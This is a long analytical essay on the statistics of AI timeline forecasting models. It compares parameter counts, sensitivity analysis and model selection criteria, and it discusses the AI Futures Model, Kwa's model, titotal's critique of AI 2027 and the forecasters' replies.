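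But the parameter has to be extremely precise, as Mother Jones explained. Its digits store the data. For example, if the data are 0.42, 0.17 and 0.93, a modeler can set the parameter to 0.421793 and define the model's value at point x as the xth pair of digits. Piantadosi's formula does something similar with a smooth curve. The parameter can run to tens of thousands of digits in *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019), which builds on his work.

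A model with one parameter isn't necessarily simpler than a model with two. A single 52-digit parameter could store the time horizons of the 13 AI models that METR first tested, at four digits each. A model built this way would match METR's data but couldn't forecast the next time horizon, because the data don't determine any digits after the 52nd. Timeline models don't use such tricks, and their parameters seldom have more than two or three meaningful digits.

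A parameter can also replace a whole calculation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a model with three main parameters. One is how much faster software progress becomes once AI can fully automate AI research, which Forethought put at between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. It based the range on surveys of AI researchers, a list of specific gains and a simple Cobb-Douglas model, whose inputs aren't included in the count of three. The AI Futures Model calculates the corresponding speed-up inside the simulation, so its count includes all of the inputs.

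### The effective number of parameters

Statisticians who fit models to data often use the effective number of parameters instead of a simple count. This number weights each parameter by how much the data, rather than the modeler's prior assumptions, determine its value. *Half of a parameter* introduces the idea with two models of people's response times, each with the average response time as its only free parameter. One model allows the average to be any number and the other constrains it, so the first is more flexible even though a simple count treats them the same.

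For an average with a bell-shaped prior distribution and bell-shaped measurement error, the effective number is

p = τ² / (τ² + s²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the prior and s is the standard error of the average that the measurements alone would give. With a very wide prior, p is close to 1 and the data decide everything. If τ equals s, p is 0.5 and the average counts as half a parameter. If τ is a third of s, p is only 0.1. In the simplest models, these values add up across parameters. A model with 33 parameters and tight priors can therefore have less freedom to follow the data than one with eight and loose priors, and statistical criteria that penalize complexity often use the effective number for this reason.

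This measure doesn't help much with Kwa's model, because he didn't fit it to data. The simulation draws from his ranges without comparing the results with anything, so by the definition above it has zero effective parameters. The model therefore can't overfit in the usual sense, but this also means Kwa didn't use data to correct his guesses. A forecaster can still fit such a model informally by adjusting a range until the resulting dates seem reasonable, and no formula measures that.

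Neither the tally nor the effective number includes the choice of equations. Kwa used a logistic curve to model automation because he considered it the simplest choice. Another S-shaped curve could have the same number of parameters and take much longer to get from 90% to 99% automation. Trying several curves and keeping the one that looks best gives a modeler some of the freedom of extra parameters without raising the count.

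Modelers can include a choice between equations in the parameter count by making the choice itself a parameter. *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates* (Puy, Beneventano and colleagues, 2022) does this for a model of how much water farmers need for irrigation. The model requires an estimate of evaporation from a reference crop, which scientists can calculate with about 50 different equations. Estimates from two of the most popular equations can differ by a factor of two or more.

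Puy and colleagues added a "trigger", a parameter whose random value determines which of these two equations each run uses. The number of influential parameters in the complete model rose only from five to six, but the results became much more uncertain than with either equation alone. Similarly, the doubling difficulty growth factor in the AI Futures Model determines whether growth is exponential or superexponential.

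### Changing one input at a time

Another way to count parameters is by their effect on the forecast. The simplest form of sensitivity analysis changes one input and leaves the others at their central values. In the central case of the revenue extrapolation, revenue starts at $20 billion, grows 4.1-fold a year, and reaches $100 trillion in 6.0 years.

| Input changed | Years to reach the target | Difference |
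|---|---|---|
| Growth of 3-fold or 5-fold a year | 7.8 or 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Target of $100 trillion or $10 trillion | 6.0 or 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Starting revenue of $15 billion or $25 billion | 6.2 or 5.9 | 0.4 |

All three inputs count equally in a tally, but the starting revenue hardly matters here. The ranking depends partly on how wide the forecaster made each range, as it does in any sensitivity analysis of judgmental inputs. If the target could be as low as $1 trillion, the extrapolation could reach it in 2.8 years. Varying the target would then change the arrival time by 3.3 years, and the target would matter more than growth.

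This method also misses interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. A simplified time-horizon model has a large interaction between its two uncertain inputs, which are the horizon the milestone requires and whether each doubling takes as long as the one before or 10% less. The model starts from a horizon of 50 minutes, its first doubling takes seven months, and it ignores any effect of AI on research.

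| Required horizon | Equal doubling times | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 4.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 125 years of work | 10.6 years | 5.0 years |

Suppose the central case is 3.2 years, with a required horizon of one month and shrinking doubling times. Making only the doubling times equal adds 1.2 years, and lengthening only the horizon adds 1.7 years. Making both changes adds 7.4 years, compared with about three years for the sum of the separate effects. The combined delay is larger because the longer horizon takes 18 doublings instead of eight, and the later doublings take much longer when doubling times don't shrink.

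### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and works out how much of the spread in the forecast comes from each. The first-order index for an input X_i is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y),

where Y is the forecast. To calculate it, an analyst fixes X_i at one value, lets all the other inputs vary and takes the average forecast. The analyst repeats this for other values of X_i, calculates the variance of the averages and divides it by the total variance of the forecast.

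The indices for the revenue extrapolation can be calculated by hand. Suppose growth is 3-fold or 5-fold and the target is $10 trillion or $100 trillion, with all four combinations equally likely. Revenue reaches the lower and higher targets in 5.7 and 7.8 years at 3-fold growth, and in 3.9 and 5.3 years at 5-fold growth. The variance of these four results is 1.94. The average is 6.7 years at 3-fold growth and 4.6 years at 5-fold growth, and the variance of those two averages is 1.13. The index for growth is therefore 1.13/1.94, or 0.58. The same steps give 0.40 for the target, and the remaining 0.01 comes from the interaction between growth and target.

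In the time-horizon example, the pattern of doubling times accounts for 37% of the variance, the required horizon for 48% and their interaction for 15%. An input's total-order index is the share from its own effect plus the share from every interaction involving it, which gives 0.52 for the doubling times and 0.63 for the horizon. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

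An input's first-order index also gives the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if researchers learned the input's true value, so it is a guide to what they should measure. The same share disappears, on average, when a modeler picks a value from the input's distribution and treats it as certain, so the index also estimates how much false confidence deleting that parameter would create.

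The variance divides this neatly only if the inputs vary independently, as Kwa's do. The AI Futures developers correlated some of their inputs, so in runs where AI improves quickly at coding, it also tends to improve quickly at research taste. Their model would therefore need a more elaborate version of the method.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. The procedure that Puy and colleagues used requires 2k + 2 batches of runs for k uncertain inputs. With 33 inputs and 1,024 runs per batch, that comes to about 70,000 runs. The AI Futures Model took about a second per run on its developers' server, so the whole analysis would take around 19 hours.

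### Which inputs dominate the timeline models

In the AI Futures Model, the arrival date of the Automated Coder depends mainly on three time-horizon inputs, according to Kwa's summary of the developers' sensitivity analysis: how superexponential the growth is, the present doubling time, and the horizon that an Automated Coder needs. In the same analysis, the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves with effective compute. Several other inputs can extend this period beyond six and a half years. One is how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research, for which the developers' 90% interval is 2 to 201 times.

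The doubling difficulty growth factor has the most striking effect of any parameter, but the size of that effect depends heavily on the other inputs. Kwa reported 2049 for the Automated Coder if growth is exponential, and a reader who tried the same setting on the model's website got 2042. Kokotajlo made the change with his own values for everything else and got 2034, five years later than his usual 2029. With exponential growth and the four-month doubling time of recent years, he got 2030. His dates are probably earlier partly because he requires a shorter horizon than Lifland's 125 years, so the growth factor affects fewer doublings.

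Kokotajlo also doubted that he should hold his other inputs fixed. He thought a forecaster who insists on exponential growth must mean something different by "time horizon", since an exponential trend never makes the horizon infinite. The horizon required for an Automated Coder might then have to change too, in which case a test that changes only the growth factor combines inputs that no forecaster would choose together.

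Kwa complained that the number of parameters was overwhelming and that he had to trust whoever had estimated them. The developers cited their sensitivity analysis and replied that some parameters matter much more than others, and that the five main sliders on the website control the ones that most affect both timelines and takeoff. Users can also simplify the model with checkboxes that turn some features off.

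This makes the model easier to explore and helps critics decide where to start. It does less to address the complaint about trust, because the other 28 or so parameters look unimportant only within the ranges the developers gave them, and turning off a feature replaces an uncertain value with a fixed one.

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, β and 1/v had the largest effects. His method is close to calculating E[Y | X_i], except that he plotted medians instead of means. This is better than holding the other inputs at central values, but it doesn't separate out interactions. For example, he wrote that dates after 2036 would require both a high β and a high 1/v, but his plots don't show that combination.

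A larger gap in Kwa's analysis is that he didn't vary some inputs. He listed a single value for the growth of software efficiency in January 2026 and single paths for staff and computing power, so their measured effect on the spread is zero. Yet he named the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties behind timelines.

The hand calculation for his model gives an idea of what this leaves out. It gave September 2031 when software efficiency grew at a constant fivefold a year. Threefold growth would move the date to early 2033, and eightfold growth would move it to autumn 2030. That difference of more than two years is about twice the effect of varying the starting share of automated tasks across its whole range.

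Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* ranks the parameters of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model by importance. Epoch calls this analysis "superficial" and recommends the Monte Carlo results as the best summary of what the model implies.

### Do extra parameters make a forecast less certain?

Puy and colleagues studied how the uncertainty of a model's output changes as modelers add detail. They focused on models that, like most timeline models, nobody can properly check against data. They measured complexity by two "effective dimensions". One, k_t, is the number of parameters with a total-order index above 0.05. The other, k_s, is the size of the largest group of interacting parameters needed to account for 99% of the variance. It is 1 if every parameter acts separately and 2 if pairs matter. In the revenue example both are 2, but k_s is barely above 1 by this measure, because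 growth and the target acting separately account for 98.6% of the variance, just short of the 99% threshold.

Researchers generated more than two million artificial models by combining 13 kinds of curve at random. Uncertainty tended to rise with the number of parameters and with how many of them interacted at once. The interactions mattered more than the number of parameters. When the number of parameters was held at 15, uncertainty still rose as the researchers added interactions among larger groups. Adding parameters without those interactions didn't necessarily raise it.

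They found the same tendency in a model of radioactive waste leaking from a repository, first into a buffer, then the surrounding rock and finally drinking water. As they added these stages, the number of influential parameters rose from one to two, then five, then six. Uncertainty rose most when the waste entered the rock. They concluded that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer instead of the dose that reaches people, which the model can't predict well.

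The three stages of the AI Futures Model form a similar chain, and each adds uncertain inputs. Kokotajlo said he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, though his reason was that researchers understand takeoff poorly.

Adding detail to a model doesn't always widen the spread of its results. When Puy and colleagues compared three models of the COVID-19 epidemic, adding vaccination to the simplest one left the uncertainty almost unchanged, and only the third, with several vaccination strategies, was clearly more uncertain. The AI Futures Model gives a narrower takeoff forecast than the AI 2027 takeoff model, with less probability on both very fast and very slow takeoffs. After a brief investigation, its developers thought the main reason was growth in computing power, which the old model had left out. That growth keeps progress going in runs where it would otherwise stall.

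A wider spread may also represent the uncertainty more accurately. Puy and colleagues thought detailed models were useful for exploring what a set of assumptions implies, but they objected when the makers of such models didn't carry the uncertainty of the inputs through to the output. The AI Futures Project does carry it through, and one result is the long tail of late dates in its simulations.

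## Where do the values come from when there is little data?

Forecasters have little data for most of the inputs to a timeline model, and they admit it. Kwa relies on educated guesses, and so does Kokotajlo, who wrote of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast that he "just made guesses about the parameters and then we calculated the results."

Some guesses have more evidence behind them than others. A value can come from a measurement, a curve fitted to measurements, another model, other people's opinions, or the forecaster's own judgment.

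| Origin of the value | Example from the AI Futures Project | Example from Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The time horizon of each AI system that METR tested | None |
| Fitted curve | Tenfold growth in the leading AI company's revenue for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities | None |
| Another model | The uplift an Automated Coder would provide in a small uplift model, adjusted from the full model's figure | Growth of computing power after 2030, which approximates the AI Futures Model's |
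| Other people's opinions | Present uplift, which draws on a survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic | The slowness of automation, for which Kwa also gives a colleague's range |
| The forecaster's judgment | The time horizon that an Automated Coder would need | The range for β, from 0.3 to 1 |

The closest thing to a measurement in Kwa's list is the growth of computing power until 2029, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimates.

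Many values have several origins. One input to the August forecast is the doubling time of the gain from AI tools, defined as uplift minus 1. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in a survey in autumn 2025 and 4 in another about seven months later. The gain therefore rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a system ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. The forecasters replaced its release date with the date on which the trend would have reached the same level, and got a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had the impression that growth was slower.

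About half of the increase from two months to five thus came from a correction based on data, and the other half from judgment. The survey figures are also hard to compare, because the first is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

A forecaster who knows what date an input will produce can also drift toward a preferred answer. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters said they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Lifland saw the small uplift model's results before he set his uplift values.

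### How long a task must an Automated Coder manage?

One of the most important inputs in the AI Futures Model, the time horizon of an Automated Coder, is almost entirely a judgment. An Automated Coder has to be so useful that an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Nobody can measure the time horizon of such a system before it exists, so each forecaster has to guess how METR's tasks relate to the engineers' work.

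Forecasters' guesses have been far apart from the start. According to the physicist and blogger titotal in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, Lifland required a horizon of 10 years of human work at an 80% success rate for AI 2027's superhuman coder, while his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic required a month and a half. In the AI Futures Model, Lifland required about 125 years and Kokotajlo required three.

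Lifland set AI 2027's threshold high to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks. Those tasks have clear instructions and results that are easy to check, unlike much of a programmer's work. METR also mostly timed people who were new to the code. If they are slower than experienced employees by the same factor as the contractors who repaired METR's own software, a year's work for an experienced employee might correspond to a horizon of 5 to 18 years. Allowing for vague instructions and for work that a whole team does would raise the figure further. This reasoning supports a long horizon, but it doesn't favour 125 years over 50 or 500.

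He also thought that very long tasks differ little in difficulty. In 2025 he wrote that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably feels much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. A forecaster who believes this can require a very long horizon without making the forecast date much later.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one, citing how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. He didn't calculate the new figure, and the AI Futures Project listed no such change for Lifland, who had seen the same system. Using a strong coding system does provide relevant evidence, because a forecaster may learn that the requirement is lower than they had supposed. But other forecasters can't check whether that impression justifies cutting the requirement by a factor of three.

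By August, the forecasters considered this input a huge weakness of their method. They wrote that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

### What moved the forecasts in April 2026

Besides Kokotajlo's move to mid-2028, the April update brought Lifland's median for the Automated Coder forward from early 2032 to mid-2030. The new threshold was one of four reasons that the AI Futures Project listed, and it applied only to Kokotajlo. The forecasters also switched to a revised version of METR's time-horizon measurements, added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened their estimates of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

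The shorter doubling time probably mattered more than the lower threshold. In a plain exponential extrapolation with ten doublings to go, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 15 months. Cutting the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Lifland's median also moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, although his threshold did not change.

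The doubling time has better support. METR's revised measurements showed a faster trend, and the new AI systems continued the fast growth seen since 2024. Forecasters still had to decide how much weight to give recent growth compared with the slower trend since 2019.

They also mentioned evidence that doesn't correspond to any single parameter. Anthropic's coding tool had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Events seemed to be moving at roughly 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which would put an Automated Coder in 2028. The forecasters also gave a little weight to the fact that some AI company researchers they respect still expected automated research even sooner.

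### titotal's critique of AI 2027

titotal published his critique in June 2025, after reading both the AI 2027 timelines forecast and its code. His main target was the superexponential curve, to which the forecasters gave roughly a 40% probability. The time horizon started at 15 minutes, the first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

Such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes T months, all of them together take

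T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = T / 0.1.

With a first doubling of 4 months, infinitely many doublings finish within 40 months. With AI 2027's 4.5 months, they finish within 45, or around the start of 2029 for a simulation that begins in spring 2025. After t months the horizon is

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58),

where the exponent is ln 2 / ln 0.9. This gives about two hours after one year, 38 hours after two, five working years after three, and nearly 7,000 working years after three and a half.

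The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula for the end date. A Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and found that the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, partly because the superexponential curve was only one of the possibilities. On that curve alone, and without AI speeding up research, lowering the starting horizon by this factor of 60 billion delays a 10-year horizon by only eight months.

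The required horizon has a similarly weak effect. This curve rises from Jurkovic's required horizon of a month and a half to Lifland's of 10 years in less than eight months, whereas an exponential curve with the same first doubling time takes more than two years.

titotal accepted that a curve with an infinity in it could still be a fair approximation over a short period. He wanted strong reasons for choosing it, and he found the ones on offer weak:

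- AI companies had begun releasing systems sooner after training them. The forecasters thought this made the trend look more superexponential, but titotal showed that it could make recent growth look faster than it was.
- Going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one day to two. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which have far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from.
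- The horizon had grown faster in 2024 and 2025 than before. titotal replied that a few data points couldn't establish this particular curve, and that the speed-up might be a one-time gain from new training methods.
- An AI better than any human should have an infinite horizon. The forecasters had their own doubts about this, because METR scores absolute success and even people succeed less often at longer tasks.

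He also objected that the forecasters included no uncertainty in two of the curve's numbers. Every run used a start of 15 minutes and a reduction of 10%, although the curve would reach infinity at 90 months with a reduction of 5% and at 30 months with one of 15%. The caption of a graph on the AI 2027 website gave the reduction as 15%.

In another part of the forecast, guessed values appeared to come from a fit to data. AI 2027's second and preferred model began with the date on which AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters described fitting a logistic curve to past scores, which gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027. titotal found that the simulation didn't use this fit and instead drew the date from ranges the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal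 first called the write-up false on this point. He withdrew the word because a table did list the ranges, but he still thought readers would get the wrong impression.

To show how much freedom modelers have in such choices, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Curve | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
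|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the rate of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's rate for 2019–2025 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 10 hours | never | never |

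Some of these curves fit only if the forecaster has a reason to ignore part of the data. The first, for example, misses the early AI systems, but a forecaster might dismiss their horizons as too short to mean anything. According to titotal, a plausible story can justify almost any of the six curves, so the dates depend heavily on which story the forecaster prefers. He endorsed none of them and didn't consider them equally likely. The middle of 2026 has since passed without a superhuman coder, which counts against the first two curves.

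### The replies from Lifland and Kokotajlo

Lifland answered for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed with several of his points. They dropped the argument about release dates, accepted that a graph they had shared didn't represent a typical run of the model, and promised to explain that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgment. They also thought the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model.

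They defended using judgment itself. Lifland said nobody could yet validate every part of a model that included all the highly relevant factors, and that forecasters should be free to adjust an estimate for factors the data don't cover. The RE-Bench fit supports his view. When titotal fitted a logistic curve without choosing its ceiling in advance, the curve levelled off at about 0.5. Reference solutions to the same tasks score 1.0, so Lifland saw no reason to give that fit any weight.

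Lifland conceded that the exact function for the superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary, but he found titotal's alternative less plausible. The revised model he had already put online that month used a range of values for the reduction in doubling times and allowed superexponential growth to begin later in a run. titotal couldn't see why growth would change its pattern partway. Lifland explained that the argument for easier doublings is much stronger at very long horizons. The revised model's two versions had medians of 2029 and 2030 for the superhuman coder, but still gave a 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

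Lifland and Kokotajlo also argued that theirs was the "least bad" timelines model available. Publishing it explained where the dates in AI 2027 came from and gave others something to criticize and improve. titotal accepted rough models as an intellectual exercise, but he had seen people base life decisions on this one. He thought a forecast needed strong conceptual reasons or a good match with existing data before anyone used it that way.

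One reader who sided with titotal suspected that the forecasters had tuned the parameters to support their intuitions. This reader wrote that someone who picks whatever values feel right for a very sensitive function might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland replied that he had tried not to tune the values but probably did so to some extent. He agreed that so many free parameters were a reason to distrust the forecast. He also said the modeling had changed both his and Kokotajlo's views, which would be odd if they had only used it to reproduce what they already believed.

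Lifland is right that a forecaster can't avoid judgment by leaving a mechanism out. METR's exponential trend amounts to setting the reduction in doubling times to zero, and the data don't require zero either. But this doesn't justify using exactly 10% in every run. A forecaster who knows that a number is a guess can at least give it a wide range, as the revised model did.

### Replacing a guess with uplift data

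Kwa hoped that measurements of uplift could replace some of these guesses. His argument that AI would do 95% of AI research once its time horizon reached 14 years starts from an uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026. That implies AI's share of the research rose by 0.88 logits during 2025, when he estimates the time horizon grew about eightfold. Repeating his calculation with other uplift values shows how much the result depends on that measurement. Each repetition keeps the share at the start of 2025 at 20% and assumes that every further eightfold increase in the horizon adds the same number of logits as the first.

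| Uplift at the start of 2026 | Share automated | Rise during 2025, in logits | Horizon at 95% automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 29% | 0.47 | about 100,000 years |
| 1.6 | 37.5% | 0.88 | 14 years |
| 1.8 | 44% | 1.16 | about 1 year |
| 2.0 | 50% | 1.39 | about 4 months |

Using the AI Futures Model's corrected uplift of 1.8 instead of 1.6 cuts the horizon from 14 years to about one year. Lowering it to 1.4 pushes the horizon far beyond Lifland's 125 years. The argument against very late dates is therefore strong if uplift was at least 1.6 but fails if it was a little lower. A share below 20% at the start of 2025 would make the rise steeper and strengthen Kwa's case.

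This sensitivity supports the AI Futures Model developer who doubted that uplift would give much tighter intervals than the time horizon. He could accept that the intervals from uplift might be similar or slightly tighter.

Estimates of uplift also depend on how it is defined. In the AI Futures Model, an uplift of 1.8 means that AI helps as much as having 1.8 times as many engineers would, which makes coding only √1.8, or about 1.34, times as fast. An engineer who tells a survey that AI makes them "twice as productive" could mean that AI helps as much as doubling the number of engineers, or that they code twice as fast.

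The estimates that Kokotajlo considered in August cover a wide range.

| Estimate | Uplift | Share automated by Kwa's formula |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of developers | 1.04 to 1.2 | 4% to 17% |
| Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI research labour | 1.7 | 41% |
| Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 4 | 75% |

METR considered its own figures too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that developers held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, and that many now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer measures their output. The figures from the survey of Anthropic's staff are probably too high, since the forecasters suspect that employees overestimate how much AI helps them.

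Records of finished work don't rely on people's impressions, but they can overstate how much time AI saves. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and used language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken without AI. By these estimates, 8% of contributors' days in the second quarter of 2026 produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. Kwa's July estimate that uplift at Anthropic exceeded 2 started from a similar record. The company had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in an earlier period, which is far more than the uplift he inferred.

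The 2026 measurements therefore leave present uplift less certain than Kwa's range of 1.33 to 2 suggests. The AI Futures Project nevertheless made uplift its favourite basis for forecasting the Automated Coder, because it found the uplift such a system would provide easier to judge than the required time horizon. Its small uplift model has three inputs. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time of the gain at five months, and the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, so

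t = 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028.

The full AI Futures Model implies an uplift of 32 for an Automated Coder, and using that figure adds less than four months to the forecast. By comparison, horizons of one year and 125 years are seven doublings apart, or 28 months at four months per doubling. Uncertainty about present uplift has a larger effect than the Automated Coder figure, since the forecast is May 2029 when starting from METR's 1.2 and September 2027 when starting from the 4 in Anthropic's survey.

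A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog questioned whether uplift can indicate when a company could dismiss its programmers. Uplift multiplies the work of human coders, and any multiple of zero coders is still zero. The reader thought Lifland and his colleagues needed evidence that AI was working without coders. The reply was that AI will take over coding gradually, so rising uplift indicates how close it is to doing all of it. The reader later decided that an uplift of 32 could be too high or too low a threshold. Managers might start giving work directly to AI well before uplift reaches 32, or the best programmers might pass 32 while managers still need them.

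## Why might a model with fewer parameters forecast better?

A model with fewer parameters may forecast better because it is less prone to what statisticians call overfitting, which means matching accidents in the past data. A curve with enough parameters can pass through every past measurement, including those affected by accidents, such as a test that happened to suit one AI system. The next measurements won't repeat the same accidents, so a smoother curve that misses some of the points will often forecast better. The usual complaint about large timeline models is that they rely on guesses, but overfitting can occur even when every number comes from data.

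### Bias and variance

Suppose a forecaster fits a curve to past data and uses it to predict a new value. Imagine that the same process produced fresh data many times over and the forecaster refitted the curve each time. The average squared error of the predictions would be

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between a model's average prediction and the true curve. Variance measures how much the predictions vary from one dataset to the next. Noise is the random variation in the new value, which no model can remove. An extra fitted parameter tends to lower bias because the curve can take more shapes, but it also tends to raise variance because the curve fits more of the random variation in the data.

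Extra parameters can greatly increase the variance of a forecast that goes far beyond the data. For example, 15 measurements at half-year intervals span seven years. If a straight line is fitted to them and extended seven years past the last one, its variance at that date is 1.6σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the scatter around the true curve. Adding a squared term, which lets the line bend, raises the variance to 45σ², because the effect of a small error in the bend grows with the square of the distance.

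If the measurements are time horizons on a logarithmic scale, with a scatter of half a doubling, variance alone typically puts the straight line's forecast off by a factor of 1.6 and the bending curve's forecast off by a factor of 10.

The straight line is biased if the true trend bends. When two models differ by one coefficient, the smaller one has the lower expected error as long as the true value of that coefficient is less than one standard error from zero. In this example, a bend of one standard error would put the true trend 6.6σ, or more than three doublings, away from the line after seven years. A forecaster could therefore know that the trend bends and still do better with a straight line, because 15 points are too few to estimate the bend precisely.

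### Scores that penalize extra parameters

Nobody can calculate the bias of a real forecast, because that would require knowing the true curve. Statisticians instead use scores that they can compute from the data. Most start from the likelihood, which is the probability density that a model assigns to the observed data. If L̂ is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values, k is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of data points, three common scores are

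AIC = −2 ln L̂ + 2k

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

BIC = −2 ln L̂ + k ln n.

Lower is better for all three. AIC, which the statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced in 1973, estimates how well the fitted model would predict new data from the same process. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) explains that these predictions use only the best-fitting parameter values and ignore uncertainty about them. A model typically matches the data it was fitted to better than new data, so AIC adds a penalty of 2 points per parameter, which is the average difference in large samples. This penalty is too weak in small samples, so AICc increases it.

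BIC looks similar but estimates something else, namely which model is more probable given the data. It is a large-sample approximation to −2 times the logarithm of the Bayesian marginal likelihood,

p(data | model) = ∫ p(data | θ) p(θ) dθ,

where θ stands for the parameters and p(θ) for the prior, the distribution that describes what the modeler believed about them beforehand. The marginal likelihood averages over all the parameter values that the prior allows, instead of using only the best one. It contains no explicit penalty for extra parameters, but a flexible model has to spread its probability over many possible results and so gives less to each.

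Suppose one model predicts that the next doubling of the time horizon will take between 6 and 8 months, and another predicts between 2 and 22 months, with all values in each range equally likely. If the doubling takes 7 months, the first model has a marginal likelihood ten times as high, because it spread its probability over 2 months instead of 20. If the doubling takes 12 months, the first model is ruled out. The size of the penalty for predicting a wider range depends on the prior. If the second model's range had been 4 to 10 months, a 7-month doubling would have favoured the first model by only three to one.

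Another Bayesian score measures prediction directly. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) defines ELPD as the expected log pointwise predictive density for a new dataset. Since the new dataset doesn't exist, ELPD-LOO estimates this by leaving out one data point at a time:

ELPD-LOO = Σ ln p(yᵢ | all the data except yᵢ).

Here a higher score is better. An overfitted model scores low because it predicts the missing points badly. Unlike AIC, the score accounts for uncertainty about the parameters.

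### An example with 15 data points

If the errors are Gaussian (bell-shaped), −2 ln L̂ equals n × ln(sum of squared errors) plus a constant. This makes it easy to calculate how much better a larger model must fit. The variance of the errors counts as a parameter, so k is 3 for a straight line, which has two coefficients, and 4 for a curve with three coefficients.

The complete AICc penalty simplifies to 2kn/(n − k − 1). With 15 points, it is 8.2 for the line and 12 for the curve. To make up the difference of 3.8, the curve's sum of squared errors has to be at most 78% of the line's (e^(−3.8/15) ≈ 0.78). The same calculation gives the other required reductions.

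| | From two coefficients to three | From two coefficients to six |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in squared error required by AIC | 12% | 41% |
| Reduction required by BIC | 17% | 51% |
| Reduction required by AICc | 22% | 77% |
| Average reduction if the true trend is a straight line | 8% | 31% |

The last row shows how much useless coefficients improve the fit by chance. Adding four of them to a straight line removes, on average, nearly a third of the squared error. Even if the true trend is straight, a third coefficient reduces the error enough to meet AIC's requirement in about 22% of datasets, BIC's in 15% and AICc's in 9%.

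The required reduction in error falls quickly as the dataset grows. With 150 points, a third coefficient has to reduce the squared error by only 1.4% under AICc and 3.3% under BIC, so BIC is the stricter criterion at that sample size. Timeline forecasters' datasets are much closer in size to the small example, since METR's first time-horizon study covered 13 AI models. With 15 points, AICc is undefined for a model with 14 fitted parameters, because the formula divides by zero.

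### Why simplicity might be evidence

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so philosophers traditionally held that data can't determine which form of curve to use. They thought the choice had to depend on simplicity, background theory or prior probabilities. Those who appealed to simplicity then had to explain why anyone should expect the world to be simple.

Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, used Akaike's result to argue that data can support a conclusion about the form of a curve, because data can support an estimate of how accurately each form will predict. On this view, we can penalize a flexible family of curves without assuming that the world is simple, because such a family is more likely to fit accidental patterns in the data. *Simplicity in Model Selection*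 describes their paper as "quite a revelation" for philosophers of science, who had treated simplicity as a matter of insight rather than rules.

The justification assumes that new data will come from the same process as the old data, which limits its use for long forecasts. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) makes the same assumption about ELPD and doesn't consider shifts in the data. If growth in computing power slows sharply in 2030, the process changes, and a score calculated from data up to 2026 can't reflect it.

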